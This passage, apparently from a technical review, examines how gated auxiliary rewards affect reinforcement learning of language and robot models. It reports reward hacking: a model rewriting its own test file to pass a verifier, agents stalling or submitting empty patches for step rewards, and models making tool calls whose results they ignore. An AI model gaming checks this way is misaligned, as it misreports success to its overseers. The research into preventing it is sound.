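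Gating a length reward also weakens it, because fewer answers can receive it. Some of the accuracy gained with GDPO may therefore have come from letting the model write more. Separating the effect of gating from the effect of longer answers would require comparing the gated reward with an ungated one, weighted so that the model produces the same share of long answers.

### A bonus that a gate would disable

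Some bonuses only work without a gate. Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems, with a task reward equal to the share of tests a program passed. Only programs that passed every test could earn a length reward. In two more runs, any program that ran without a compilation or runtime error earned an extra reward of 1, even if its output was wrong.

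A program has to run without errors to pass all its tests, so if Liu and colleagues had limited the bonus for running to programs that passed everything, every successful program would have earned it. The bonus would then have increased the reward for success without distinguishing among successful programs. It can teach the model to avoid crashes only by distinguishing failing programs that run from those that crash.

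The ungated bonus reduced crashes. On average over four test sets, the share of programs with errors fell from about 21% to 14% with GRPO and from 20% to 13% with GDPO. The average pass rate rose by 1.0 point with GRPO but fell by 1.4 points with GDPO, so the bonus had no consistent effect on task success.

A model could exploit this bonus, since a program that prints a zero and stops would earn it. The results show no sign that the model did this on a large scale. One likely reason is that the task reward already gave credit for each test passed, so a program that did part of the job earned more than one that merely ran. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version with a gate on this bonus, so the case for leaving it ungated rests on this difference in reward.

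### Rewarding different solutions

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded variety among responses, which is useful only as a way of finding better solutions. To encourage a 7-billion-parameter maths model to try different approaches to a problem, they scored each response by how much it differed from the other seven in its group. One score measures how few word sequences the response shares with the others, and another measures what fraction of its formulas appear in none of them.

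The training code gives the bonus only to correct responses. It caps the score at 0.65 and multiplies it by 0.1, so the bonus is at most 0.065, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The multiplier also shrinks during training.

Hu and colleagues compared this gated version with three others, which gave the bonus to all responses, only to wrong responses, or to all responses with a penalty for length. Their training curves show that giving the bonus to all responses or only to wrong ones severely reduced test accuracy. Responses also became far longer, because long responses earned more for diversity. The length penalty stopped this growth, but accuracy remained poor, so length alone can't explain the drop in accuracy.

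The bound for ungated rewards implies that the best policy under a bonus of at most 0.065 is no more than 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate policy. A severe loss of accuracy therefore probably came from how the algorithm learned, not from which policy the reward function ranked highest.

The difference between the gated and ungated versions probably comes from the groups in which every response was wrong. If all eight responses are correct, the two versions give the same rewards, so those groups can't explain it. If some are correct and some are wrong, a bonus of 0.065 is small compared with the gap in task reward. But if all eight are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the ungated bonus full strength, as it did in Wang's household-task experiment.

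With the gate in place, Hu and colleagues tried several values for the multiplier and found that test accuracy hardly changed. Group-relative training helps explain this because it often cancels out the size of a small bonus. Which responses can earn the bonus may therefore matter more than how large it is.

Hu and colleagues also describe their bonus as potential-based shaping and offer a proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the bonus for a whole response is the diversity of its final text, so the final potential isn't zero. Grześ showed that it must be, and setting it to zero would remove the bonus from the response's undiscounted total. The diversity score also depends on the other responses in the group, while a potential may depend only on the state. Finally, the proof covers the version that failed, in which every response can earn the bonus, but not the gate that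 the successful version relied on.

The full method had higher average accuracy than a similar run with no diversity bonus, at 43.1% against 40.7% on maths tests and 58.8% against 55.2% on tests in other subjects. However, the finished model's responses were less diverse than those from the run without the bonus, scoring 0.70 against 0.81 for textual diversity and 0.48 against 0.58 for distinct formulas.

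The bonus may still have worked. Correct solutions to a problem may resemble one another more than wrong ones do, so a more accurate model could score lower on diversity. The multiplier also shrank during training, which fits a bonus intended as a temporary aid. But on these measures, anyone who wanted varied answers for their own sake would have done better without the bonus.

### A style score and a verifier that the model can cheat

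Damani and colleagues also tried adding their discriminator's style score $D$ to the task reward instead of multiplying the two. The score is near 1 for an answer that looks like the example answers and near 0 for one that doesn't. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = v + D \qquad\qquad R_{\text{product}} = v \times D$$

where $v$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two acts as a gate on style, because a rejected answer earns nothing for looking right.

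In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to repair faulty Python programs from about 22,000 examples with human-written fixes. A fix was correct if the program then passed all its tests. Trained on correctness alone, the model learned to rewrite whole programs, against the instructions in its prompt. With the product, the model made small edits like those of human programmers, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. The sum worked about as well as the product.

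The other comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine three or four integers to reach a target. The model returns its solution and a file of tests that it's supposed to leave unchanged. The verifier runs the solution against the returned test file, so the model can pass by rewriting the tests. The product performed much better than the sum. Damani and colleagues present both comparisons as plots.

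A simple calculation shows why the results could differ so much. Suppose an honest attempt at the puzzle succeeds 20% of the time, about the model's true accuracy before reinforcement learning, and looks natural enough to score $D = 0.5$ whether or not it succeeds. An attempt that rewrites the tests always passes, but the discriminator detects this and scores it $D = 0$. The table also includes an ordinary success gate, $v(1 + D)$, which Damani and colleagues didn't test.

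| Policy | Sum | Ordinary success gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle honestly | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the rewards are added, cheating earns more than honest attempts until the honest success rate passes 50%. Damani and colleagues' method eventually reached about 60%, but a model that starts at 20% gets little incentive to keep solving puzzles before it reaches that 50% threshold. Multiplying the rewards avoids this problem because cheating earns nothing from the start.

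An ordinary success gate would do worse than the sum here. It would remove the style reward from honest failures but leave cheating with its full reward of 1, so honest attempts would earn more than cheating on average only if they succeeded more than 67% of the time. The product works because the style score also controls the task reward. The experiment therefore supports making a suspect verifier's reward depend on a second check, but it doesn't show that an ordinary success gate protects against a faulty verifier.

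In bug fixing, the sum and the product reward the same behaviour most. Suppose small edits and complete rewrites both pass 65% of the time, with style scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Small edits then earn 1.15 under the sum and 0.33 under the product, while rewrites earn 0.75 and 0.07. A small edit that never fixes anything earns 0.5 under the sum, less than either. The sum gives the model little incentive to sacrifice correctness for small edits, or the reverse, because the two don't conflict and there is no easy way to cheat the tests.

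The model trained on the puzzle verifier alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the product as the reward, the rate was 1%. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the discriminator learning to detect the cheat once it became common.

How well this protection works depends on the examples. About 10% of the example solutions also rewrote the tests. An ideal discriminator scores each type of answer by how common it is among the examples relative to the model's own answers. If the model cheated 96% of the time, a cheat would score about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.96) = 0.09. If it cheated 10% of the time, a cheat would score 0.5, the same as an answer that the discriminator can't distinguish from an example. An ideal discriminator would therefore stop discouraging the cheat once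 it was no more common than in the examples. The measured cheating rate fell well below 10%, but Damani and colleagues caution that the method won't always prevent reward hacking.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

These experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models might succeed more often, so fewer groups would lack a success and an ungated bonus would have fewer chances to do harm. They might also be better at finding ways to earn the bonus without solving the task. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

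Random variation between training runs is a more immediate problem. Liu and colleagues averaged their tool-use results over five runs but give a single figure for each condition in the maths comparison. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.1-point gain with GRPO is worth about one problem. Sampling 16 answers to each problem makes the score for one trained model more precise, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

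In every case, the researchers who proposed the gated reward also ran the ungated version, usually with settings from their own method. Han and colleagues' finding that results are sensitive to the weights shows how much these settings can matter. A fairer comparison would tune the weight separately for each reward and repeat training several times. For a length reward, it would also compare accuracy at the same average length.

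The tests mostly resemble the training tasks too. Han and colleagues compared the gated and ungated rewards only on maths problems, which were much like those used in training. Their finished method also raised the smaller model's average accuracy by 4.4 points on general-knowledge and science questions, but they didn't measure how much of that gain came from the gate.

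## Experiments: how strict the gate should be and when to close it

If the gate opens only when a task is solved, a model that never solves one gets no auxiliary reward. A designer can instead open the gate for a lesser achievement, or give the auxiliary reward at a different stage of training. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several conditions for opening the gate on a task that their model almost always failed.

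### Paying a software agent for its steps

The model, with 3 billion parameters, had to fix reported faults in real software. It had 15 turns per attempt. In each turn it could run a command, view or edit a file, search the web, or submit its changes to the code (a patch), which ended the attempt. The task reward depended on how far it got:

| End of the attempt | Task reward |
|---|---|
| No submission | −2 |
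| Submission with no changes | −1 |
| Changes that fail the tests | 0 |
| Changes that pass the tests | 10 |

The model could also earn auxiliary rewards in every turn: 0.1 for the right format, 0.1 for a tool call that ran without error, and 0.1 or 0.2 for the choice of tool. It could therefore earn up to 0.4 per turn, or 6 over fifteen turns.

If these rewards are simply added, an agent that runs fifteen harmless commands and never submits earns −2 + 6 = 4, while one that submits a faulty patch on turn five earns 0 + 2 = 2. A faulty patch earns more than stalling only if the agent submits it after turn ten. A patch that passes the tests always earns more than 10, but this model hardly ever produced one.

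Sun and colleagues propose Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA), which withholds all step rewards if the attempt ends without a submission or with an empty patch. This is a threshold gate, because even a patch that fails its tests opens it. With this gate, stalling for fifteen turns earns −2, while the faulty patch on turn five still earns 2.

They compared the gated and added rewards on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Both versions started from a model trained to imitate about 3,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The results are averages over three random seeds.

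| Training | Submitted | Submitted with changes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Added rewards, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Added rewards, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gated rewards, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

With added rewards, the total reward rose throughout training while the task reward fell. The model learned to repeat the same file-search command until it ran out of turns.

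The gate prevented that collapse, but the model didn't learn to repair software. It solved 0.2% of the issues, or one in 500, both before and after training. DeepSeek-V3 solved 16.4% in the same environment, so some of the issues were solvable there.

Most of the additional submissions were also empty. Before reinforcement learning, 28.0% of attempts ended in an empty patch, compared with 71.4% at step 75. The share of attempts that changed any code barely rose, and by step 100 it was below its starting level. The paper's headline figures, 93.8% submitted and 23.8% with changes, come from different points in training.

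The gate was closed for empty patches, so the step rewards can't have directly encouraged submitting them. The task reward probably did, since an empty patch earns −1 and no submission earns −2. The gate contributed by keeping the step rewards from outweighing that difference of 1.

The results were somewhat better on a set of 50 Linux kernel crashes. The share of attempts with changes rose from 12% to 42% by step 75, but the model still fixed none of the crashes.

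### Where to set the threshold

Sun and colleagues also trained the model with four different thresholds, and plotted how often it submitted and how often it changed the code.

| Attempts that earn step rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Severe decline after 75 steps, with both rates falling to zero |
| Any submission, even an empty one | Both rates improved |
| A patch with changes | The setting of the main experiment |
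| A patch that passes the tests | Both rates improved, but more slowly than when any submission counted |

The paper's formula and its written explanation differ on whether an attempt that exactly meets the threshold gets step rewards. The table follows the explanation. Under the formula, the main experiment would have given step rewards only to patches that passed the tests, and the strictest setting would never have given them. The explanation fits the training curves better, because step rewards rose during gated training even though the model's patches almost never passed the tests.

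The strictest of the four settings is the most informative. Its gate requires a solution, and a model that solves one issue in 500 almost never opens it, so this run was close to training without any step rewards. The model still improved, so it didn't need step rewards to avoid collapse. The remaining argument for step rewards is that they speed up learning, and that speedup was in submissions and changes, not repairs.

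A looser threshold helps because the model can reach it. If 19.6% of attempts change the code, a group of eight independent attempts contains at least one such attempt 83% of the time. If 0.2% of attempts solve the issue, a group contains a solution less than 2% of the time. For a model this weak, only the looser gate, which requires changing the code rather than passing the tests, can affect training almost immediately.

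But a loose threshold is easy to exploit. An agent could open G-RA's main gate by adding a blank line to any file. It would also earn more by delaying, since a faulty patch earns up to 6 on turn fifteen but only up to 2 on turn five. The model doesn't seem to have discovered the blank-line exploit on SWE-bench Verified, where at most 24% of its attempts changed anything, but a more capable model might, or the same model in a longer run.

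### A smooth gate for a search agent

A smooth gate needs no threshold. Verma gave one to a search agent with 4 billion parameters after several other rewards had disappointed.

Verma first rewarded only correct final answers. Performance rose, then stalled at around 2,000 steps, below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then made several changes that kept the model learning, including replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 gives an answer the same credit whether the model guessed it or found it by searching. The model still answered from memory when it should have searched, and it sometimes searched without using what it found.

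Verma then added rewards for behaviour. When Verma simply summed these with the answer score, the agent learned to favour them over good answers, and exact-match accuracy fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. To fix this, Verma used the gate $F\,\sigma(F)$ described earlier, where $F$ is the F1 score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

| F1 score | Share of the behaviour terms that counts |
|---|---|
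| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |

The sigmoid contributes little to this because it rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 between $F = 0$ and $F = 1$. Multiplying by $F$ alone would give almost the same gate on a slightly different scale.

The gate takes its name from SiLU, also called Swish, a smooth function that many neural networks contain. Smoothness matters inside a network because training has to differentiate through every layer. It would be a mistake to conclude that a gate on the reward must be differentiable too. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, estimate the direction of improvement as

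$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{attempt}) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(\text{attempt})$ is the probability that the model produces the attempt. The algorithm differentiates that probability. The reward $R$ is just a number that multiplies the result, and it can come from a formula with jumps in it, or from a human judge. F1 is itself a count of matching words, with no derivative with respect to the model's parameters.

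A smooth gate does give graded credit. Suppose no answer in a group is fully right, but one scores 0.6 and another 0.3. A gate that requires an exact match gives neither any credit for its behaviour, while a smooth gate gives the better answer more than twice as much as the other. This benefit disappears when every answer scores zero. Verma warns that a gate then recreates the cold start, since good searches that end in useless answers earn nothing.

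Verma also found that a run trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one with several rewards did not, and that the agent spammed tool calls when it had no rewards for behaviour. Both findings support using auxiliary rewards, but neither compares different shapes of gate. The book is a self-published case report, and Verma lists some ablations (runs that remove one component at a time) as partial or still open. It is reasonable evidence that adding the rewards together went wrong for this agent, but weak evidence for this particular formula.

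### Getting a first success

One of Verma's largest gains came from raising the limit on the number of turns to four, with no change to the reward. The agent had kept failing questions that needed two or three searches because it ran out of turns before it could answer. The higher limit raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. No gate could have fixed this problem, so it makes sense to check for such limits before changing the reward.

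If the model can succeed but rarely does, a common remedy is a supervised warm-up, where it imitates successful attempts before reinforcement learning begins. Few experiments measure the benefit of this. Sun and colleagues gave the same warm-up to both versions they compared, so their results can't isolate its effect. After the warm-up, the model could solve only one issue in 500. It had learned the procedure for working on a repository well enough to submit about half the time, but not how to find and fix the fault.

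The quality of the warm-up examples also matters, because training on poor ones can be worse than no warm-up. In *S1-VL*, ScienceOne AI (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that writes code to crop and enlarge images while it reasons about them. The starting model scored 82.6% on HRBench-4K, a test of detail in high-resolution images. Supervised training raised the score to 85.0% when the examples were filtered to remove faults such as redundant crops and blank images, but lowered it to 80.3% when they were not.

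They also removed problems that a preliminary model had failed in all sixteen attempts, because they thought such problems probably contained errors. Removing these problems makes a group more likely to contain a success, whatever the reason for the failures. But the model then never trains on the problems that are hardest for it, some of which may have been sound.

Partial credit lets the model keep learning from those problems, but it may learn only what the partial credit measures. Verma's agent learned to guess better, and the software agent learned to submit empty patches. Partial credit had a better result in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools on images. One tool draws lines and points on charts. The first reward for using it gave credit only if the mark fell within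 10 pixels of the right place. A graded reward, which increased as the mark got closer, raised accuracy on a chart test from 37.9% to 39.1%. The gain is small and comes from a single comparison, but the reward measured something close to the skill the model needed.

### A bonus for using the tool at all

Sometimes a model can solve the task but never tries the behaviour the designer hopes will help. ScienceOne AI ran into this when their model stopped using its image tools during reinforcement learning. The reward gave 0.5 for a right answer, up to 0.3 for consistent reasoning and up to 0.2 for efficiency. An attempt got the full 0.2 for efficiency if it made zero or one tool calls, and less if it made more. So the model lost no reward by avoiding tools, and it also avoided a check on whether it had cropped the right part of the image.

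ScienceOne AI then split the 0.2 into an efficiency score and a bonus for using a tool at least once, each worth 0.1. An attempt that uses no tool now gets neither. An attempt with one call gets the full 0.2, and the total falls with further calls, reaching 0.1 at the maximum of eight calls.

It is unclear whether the bonus has a success gate. *S1-VL* says in its text that a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, which would gate the bonus, but under the printed formula a wrong answer with one tool call still earns 0.2, plus any consistency reward. On either reading, a model that could answer correctly from the original image earns 0.2 more if it makes a pointless crop first.

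The paper describes the bonus as encouragement for early exploration but doesn't specify when the bonus stops. Its evidence for the change in formula is a reward curve for each version. The curves support the claim that the model no longer settled into avoiding tools, but they can't show how much the change improved its answers, because the two formulas score the same attempt differently. The complete stage of reinforcement learning with tools raised the HRBench-4K score from 86.4% to 91.4%, but ScienceOne AI didn't report a score for that stage without the bonus.

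### Teaching the tool before the task

Staged training has better evidence because Dong and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on the same model. Their method, ToolsRL, trains the model on tool use for 200 steps and then on answers for another 200. The tools can zoom in on, rotate, flip, or draw on an image.

In the tool stage, the training data specify what a good tool call would do: enlarge a box around the relevant object, or turn the page upright. The reward therefore measures how well the model used the tool, whereas the bonus in *S1-VL* depends only on whether it used one. In the answer stage, the model may still use the tools, but it earns reward only for right answers and the required format.

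The table gives scores on a test with rotated and flipped documents, along with the simple average of all eleven scores in the paper's comparison.

| Training | Rotated documents | Average of eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 55.9 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| Answers, plus a bonus for tool use on right answers | 71.1 | 63.4 |
| Answers, plus an ungated reward for accurate tool use | 58.1 | 62.3 |
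| Accurate tool use first, then answers | 77.3 | 67.8 |

Dong and colleagues took the success-gated bonus from an earlier method, DeepEyes. It helped a great deal with rotated documents, where rotating the page is an obvious first step. It made little difference to most of the other scores and lowered two by eight or nine points. The ungated reward did worse than training on answers alone in nine of the eleven scores.

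The gap between the third and fourth rows can't be attributed to the gate alone, because the two rewards also measure different things. The gated bonus rewards any tool call, while the ungated reward depends on how accurate the call was.

The last two rows make a fairer comparison, since they use the same rewards for tool use and differ in when the model receives them. Separating the stages raised the average by 5.5 points. Dong and colleagues explain this by saying that the two objectives conflict, and that the model tended to fall back on reasoning in text when trained on both at once. The staged model may also have had more training in total, with 200 steps in each stage, which would account for some of the gain.

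They also looked at individual attempts by the model with the gated bonus and found that it often answered before calling a tool. A success gate can't prevent this padding, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the tool call comes before or after the answer. They give examples of this pattern but don't report how common it was.

Rewarding tool use on its own also has loopholes. When the tool stage mixed rotated pages with upright originals, the model often picked the original image as correct without checking its orientation. Using only altered images raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of tool calls from 7.0 to 4.3. The method also needs each training example to be labeled with the right tool call. Dong and colleagues had to exclude two chart datasets from the tool stage because the datasets lacked these labels.

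In the answer stage, the model called tools more often as training continued, even though it no longer earned a direct reward for doing so. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agent's score collapsed as the exploration bonus faded. A plausible explanation is that tool calls were already helping the model reach right answers, so the task reward was enough to sustain them. A designer can test when to close the gate by pausing the auxiliary reward and checking whether the task reward sustains the behaviour.

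These results don't show that staging can help a model learn from a complete cold start, because the model already scored about 50 on the rotated documents before any of this training. It could do the task fairly often but lacked skill with the tools.

### Adding penalties after the task

In robotics, the reverse order may work best. The auxiliary rewards are often penalties on how the robot moves, and a robot that hasn't learned its task can avoid most of them by keeping still. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, therefore train on the task first and add the auxiliary terms later. This is in effect a context gate that depends on the stage of training.

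The experiments compared applying a penalty for large actions from the start with adding it later, on fifteen simulated control tasks. They covered two learning algorithms and two penalty weights, with four runs of each combination. On a task where a mechanical finger has to spin an object, one of the algorithms scored −118 with the penalty present from the start and 545 with the penalty added later. On a task where a two-legged figure has to run, the scores were −15 and 165. Without the delay, the agents mostly learned to avoid the penalty and did not learn the task.

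The evidence is also strongest on those two tasks. Freitag and colleagues call a difference clear when the standard deviations of the two methods don't overlap. By that standard, the delay helped on these two tasks with both algorithms and both weights, and made no clear difference on any of the other thirteen. Some of those thirteen were easy with the penalty in place. On others, the runs varied too much to tell whether the delay mattered. In one object-turning task, the average fell from 384 to 28, with standard deviations of around 500.

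The penalty starts once a measure of how well the agent has learned the task stays past a set threshold. On three tasks, this rule did at least as well as starting the penalty after an eighth, a third or half of training. On a simulated mobile robot, phasing the penalty in over 50,000 or 100,000 steps worked about as well as adding it all at once. Resetting the agent's network when the penalty started removed much of the benefit, which suggests that the delay helps because the agent already has a competent policy by then.

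Delaying the penalties doesn't help if the agent can't learn the task from the task reward alone. In several of the hardest tasks, the agent failed to do so in some or all of the runs, so the switch never happened. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier study of driving decisions for autonomous trucks, which used three stages of rewards and found the approach largely ineffective.

A designer can avoid fixed stages by letting a second learning agent set the weights. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such an agent, called a teacher, which adjusts the weight on each auxiliary reward during training and is rewarded when the robot does well at the main task. In simulated off-road driving, the robot reached its goal in 76.7% of trials, compared with 34.4% when experts had fixed the weights in advance. In narrow corridors, success rose only from 80.3% to 82.7%. Weights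 that changed at random did worse than fixed ones in both settings, so changing the weights does not by itself explain the improvement.

Wang and colleagues had expected the robot to rely on its auxiliary rewards less and less. In the off-road task, the weight on progress toward the goal fell from 0.45 to 0.32. But the weights on driving fast and on not stalling rose from 0.52 to 0.65 in the second half of training, while the weight on the penalty for tilting rose and then fell. Withdrawing all four rewards at the same point in training would have removed two of them while the teacher was increasing their weights.

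## Experiments: whether gated behaviours persist when they no longer help

The bonus stops when training ends, but the model may keep searching or zooming in even when this doesn't help it answer the question. A success gate does little to prevent this habit, because it rewards the behaviour in every successful attempt that includes it, whether or not the behaviour helped.

### Credit without cause

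Group-relative training gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model reasons its way to the right answer and also runs a search that it ignores, the search is reinforced as much as the reasoning. With the task reward alone, this evens out on average, because attempts with a useless search fail as often as attempts without one. A gated bonus reinforces searching even when it doesn't change the success rate, because the gate only scales the average bonus by that rate. At a success rate of 95%, a bonus of 0.3 still adds 0.285 on average, so the gate barely reduces the incentive to search on easy questions, where the model is least likely to need it.

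The habit may also be hard to undo. Suppose the model now searches on every attempt, and two attempts in a group of four are correct. The rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Removing the bonus would change the rewards to 1, 1, 0 and 0 but leave the advantages the same, because the group has no attempt without a search to compare against. A flat penalty for searching would also cancel out.

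Earlier experiments had shown that an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), Shah and colleagues describe a language model that was given examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question.

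Neither study varied a gate or used a bonus for the behaviour that persisted. Both show that a behaviour can persist after it stops being useful, even without a direct reward. A gated bonus adds a direct reward to the same association.

### A bonus for zooming in

Much of the relevant evidence comes from models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of a picture. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their 7-billion-parameter model tended not to zoom in at first. They added a bonus that the model could earn only by answering correctly and zooming in at least once. They also dropped training questions that the starting model always or never got right. Accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, rose from 71.2% to 90.1%.

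Zheng and colleagues say that requiring a correct answer discourages unnecessary zooming. The requirement removes the reward for zooming when the answer is wrong, but an unnecessary zoom still earns the full bonus when the answer is right.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tried this bonus on questions where zooming helps only sometimes. The questions are about spatial relationships in photographs, such as which of two objects a man is facing. They trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model which had already learned to zoom in earlier training, on 1,200 questions. The table gives accuracy on 3DSRBench, a separate test of 5,250 questions, and the share of attempts in which the model zoomed at the start and end of training.

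| Training | Accuracy | Attempts that zoomed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 59.2% | about 20% → 2% |
| Added bonus for correct answers with a zoom | 59.9% | about 20% → 100% |
| Reward for correct answers only, zooming banned | 58.1% | 0% throughout |
| Reward for correct answers, with encouragement to vary the output | 62.9% | about 20% → 3% |

With the bonus, the model zoomed on every attempt and scored 0.7 points higher than a model that hardly ever zoomed. That gain is too small to mean much, because an automatic judge identified the option each response chose, and human checkers disagreed with it on 4.4% of a sample of 384. Nearly all the extra zooming was therefore unnecessary for accuracy on this test. Partway through training, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one without it, but its crops were no more widely spread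 across the image.

The pattern recurred on a set of medical images, with a different model and a larger choice of tools. The bonus led the model to use tools almost always, with 47.2% accuracy, compared with 46.3% without the bonus. On the spatial questions, Kim and colleagues also tried PixelReasoner's bonus, which doesn't require a correct answer and shrinks as tool use rises toward a target. This bonus raised tool use to nearly 100% within 20 training steps.

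The ban on zooming applied during training as well as testing, so the third row describes a separately trained model. It does not show how the model in the second row would perform if it lost its tool. The model trained without zooming was 1.1 points less accurate than the one that was free to zoom and had almost stopped by the end. Kim and colleagues conclude that zooming served as scaffolding, helping the model learn even though the model later hardly used it.

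The last row further supports that idea. Kim and colleagues encouraged the model to vary its choice of tokens, which raised accuracy to 62.9% when it could zoom but only to 57.8% when zooming was banned. Encouraging variety for only the first 60 training steps kept most of the gain, at 62.5%. Early exploration with the tool seems to have mattered more than how often the trained model used it.

The first row is also evidence that a habit can fade. Mini-o3 initially zoomed on about 20% of attempts, and training on correct answers alone almost eliminated zooming within 80 steps. But the algorithm had plenty of attempts without a zoom for comparison. The model trained with the bonus ended up zooming on 100% of attempts, which left none without a zoom to compare against. Kim and colleagues didn't continue its training without the bonus to see whether its zooming would fade too.

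On CV-Bench-3D, a more basic test of depth perception with 1,200 questions, the model trained with the bonus scored 74.5%, compared with 76.7% for the one trained on correct answers alone and 77.6% for Mini-o3 before either kind of training. The gap between the two trained models is about 26 questions. Needless zooming may have caused this gap, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

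### When a call helps and when it does harm

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the benefits of zooming from its harms. At regular points in training, they tested each model with and without the zoom tool. Zooming can correct an answer only if the model gets the question wrong without the tool, and can spoil one only if the model gets it right.

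Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL were trained on about 15,000 questions, with a reward only for correct answers. Of the two, only Qwen3-VL had specific training with the zoom tool beforehand. The figures are averages over six sets of test questions, before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
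| Chance that a zoom corrects a wrong answer | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Chance that a zoom spoils a right answer | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

Most of the improvement was in what the models could do without the tool. Zooming became much less harmful, but not clearly better at correcting wrong answers, partly because the questions the models still got wrong were the harder ones. By the end, zooming corrected more answers on the questions they had failed at the start, but it improved little on those they continued to fail without the tool.

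Ma and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a zoom. Qwen2.5-VL zoomed much more, both on questions it could already answer without zooming and on those it could not. Zooming therefore corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. The bonus made less difference to Qwen3-VL, which had prior exposure to the tool. With both models, training still reduced the harm from zooming more reliably than it improved results on hard questions.

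The final rates for Qwen2.5-VL give a rough estimate of the benefit of zooming only when necessary. If the model zoomed on every question and these rates held, zooming would correct about 4.8% of all answers and make about 2.8% wrong, a net gain of 2 points. Zooming only on the questions it would otherwise get wrong would gain 4.8 points.

### Calls whose results the model ignores

A model can also keep calling a tool after it has stopped using what the tool returns. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tests for this in DeepEyes and two other models that zoom. All three zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but having the tool raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it.

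Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models read their crops by replacing the first crop on each V\* question with either one that showed the object in question or a random one that didn't. DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it and in nearly all the crops that showed it, so its accuracy at this judgement was 50%, no better than chance.

They then repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model as it progressed. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed to zoom on fewer questions. The rate at which it reported an absent object as present rose from 51.7% to 100%. The model kept zooming frequently, even as its reports stopped depending on what the crop contained.

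This is the most direct evidence that a gated behaviour can persist after losing its function. However, the bonus applied throughout, and Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version without it. They suspect the training questions are responsible. If the model can answer a question without zooming, it earns the reward whether or not it reads the crop, so training doesn't encourage careful reading.

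That explains why the model might ignore its crops, but not why it keeps making them. The bonus could be the reason, since it rewards zooming whether or not the model uses the result. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model rewarded only for correct answers mostly stopped zooming when it could answer without it. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

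Rewarding better crops may not solve the problem either. CodeV, another model in the audit, was rewarded in training for zooming in on the right area. It learned where to look and rarely claimed to see an absent object, but it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that showed it.

### Rewarding only a measured difference

Instead of rewarding every success that includes the behaviour, a designer could reward the behaviour according to how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose a question-answering model succeeds with probability $p_1$ when it searches and $p_0$ when it doesn't, and each success with a search earns a bonus of $\lambda(p_1 - p_0)$. The expected advantage of searching is then

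$$(p_1 - p_0)(1 + \lambda\,p_1)$$

The second factor is always positive, so searching earns more only if it raises the success rate. The bonus is zero if searching makes no difference and negative if it lowers the success rate. Unlike an ordinary success gate, this reward never makes it worthwhile to sacrifice correct answers in order to search, as long as the two success rates are known exactly.

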